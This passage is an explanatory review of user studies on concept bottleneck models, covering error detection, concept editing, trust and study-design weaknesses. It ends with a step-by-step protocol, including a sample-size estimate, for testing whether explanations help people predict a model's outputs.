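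Results are mixed on whether seeing a model's concepts helps people notice its errors. When the model misjudged an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. This difference was barely significant ($p = 0.047$), and the sparrow experiment found no such difference.

People were more likely to change wrongly detected concepts than correct ones. For the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For the emails, where it is harder to say whether a concept is present, they changed 22% and 9%. Most errors therefore remained, and about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. On emails, accuracy was about the same with at least one change (82%) as without (83%). On sparrows, it was 88% with a change and 79% without.

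Bogani and colleagues also excluded participants in the sparrow experiment who had never changed a concept. The rest scored 86%, significantly more than the 79% scored by people who saw only the answer ($p = 0.049$). They present this as evidence that interaction helps. But people who choose to interact may be more careful, and the comparison group still included less careful people. They reply that the same exclusion made no difference in the email experiment. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation for the whole effect, but care may matter more in an unfamiliar task.

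Overall trust didn't differ between the groups that had the model's help. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who had changed concepts agreed less that the system could do better than a novice. Someone who has just corrected a model's mistakes may have good reason to trust it less. Only the group that could change concepts was more confident than the group without support, and only about the sparrows.

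The researchers conclude that concept models help when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and users interact. The two tasks differed in both difficulty and how clear their concepts were, so it is unclear from the experiments which of these mattered. The sparrow test was also easier than real use, because the researchers chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. In addition, 38% of the people recruited for it were left out of the analysis, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed were in the group without support, so comparisons with that group are less reliable.

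Earlier experiments were much smaller. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues in which changing concepts seemed to help people play blackjack with an inaccurate model, but each group had only 13 members. The study's second part, with dermatology experts, had no group that saw only the model's answer, so it couldn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of the model's help in general.

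### A test a team can run

Bogani and colleagues asked people for the correct answer. To test whether people understand the model, a team should instead ask them to predict the model's answer. The following procedure uses the display the team intends to publish.

1. *Choose the inputs.* Include many that the model gets wrong. Someone who knows nothing about the model can predict its output by giving the correct answer, and this works whenever the model is right.
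2. *Assign people to groups at random.* Both groups study the same examples with the model's outputs. One group also sees the scores and contributions, and the other sees no explanation.
3. *Ask about new inputs.* Show the explanation group the concept scores but not the contributions, because anyone can read the answer off a finished sum.
4. *Ask about altered inputs.* Return to an example and change one thing. In the room model from earlier, "bed" scored 0.1 and contributed −0.5 to a lead of 1.08 for living room. What would the model answer if "bed" scored 0.6? The contribution would be −3.0, so the answer would be "bedroom". Tell the other group only that the photograph now shows clearer signs of a bed.
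5. *Compare the groups.* Report the results separately for inputs that the model gets right and wrong, and keep people who ignored the explanation in the analysis. Ask how much they liked it only at the end.

Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct takes about 350 independent answers per group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Answers from the same person are usually correlated. If each person gives ten answers with a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, to about 670 answers, or 67 people, per group.

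A third group, which sees the same display with the contributions shuffled among the concepts, is worth the extra participants. If this group does as well as the group that sees the real display, people were not using the contributions. If the real display helps people with new inputs but not with altered ones, they may have learned which concepts go with which answer without learning how much each concept contributes. The team can then try fewer concepts or a different predictor and repeat the test with new participants.
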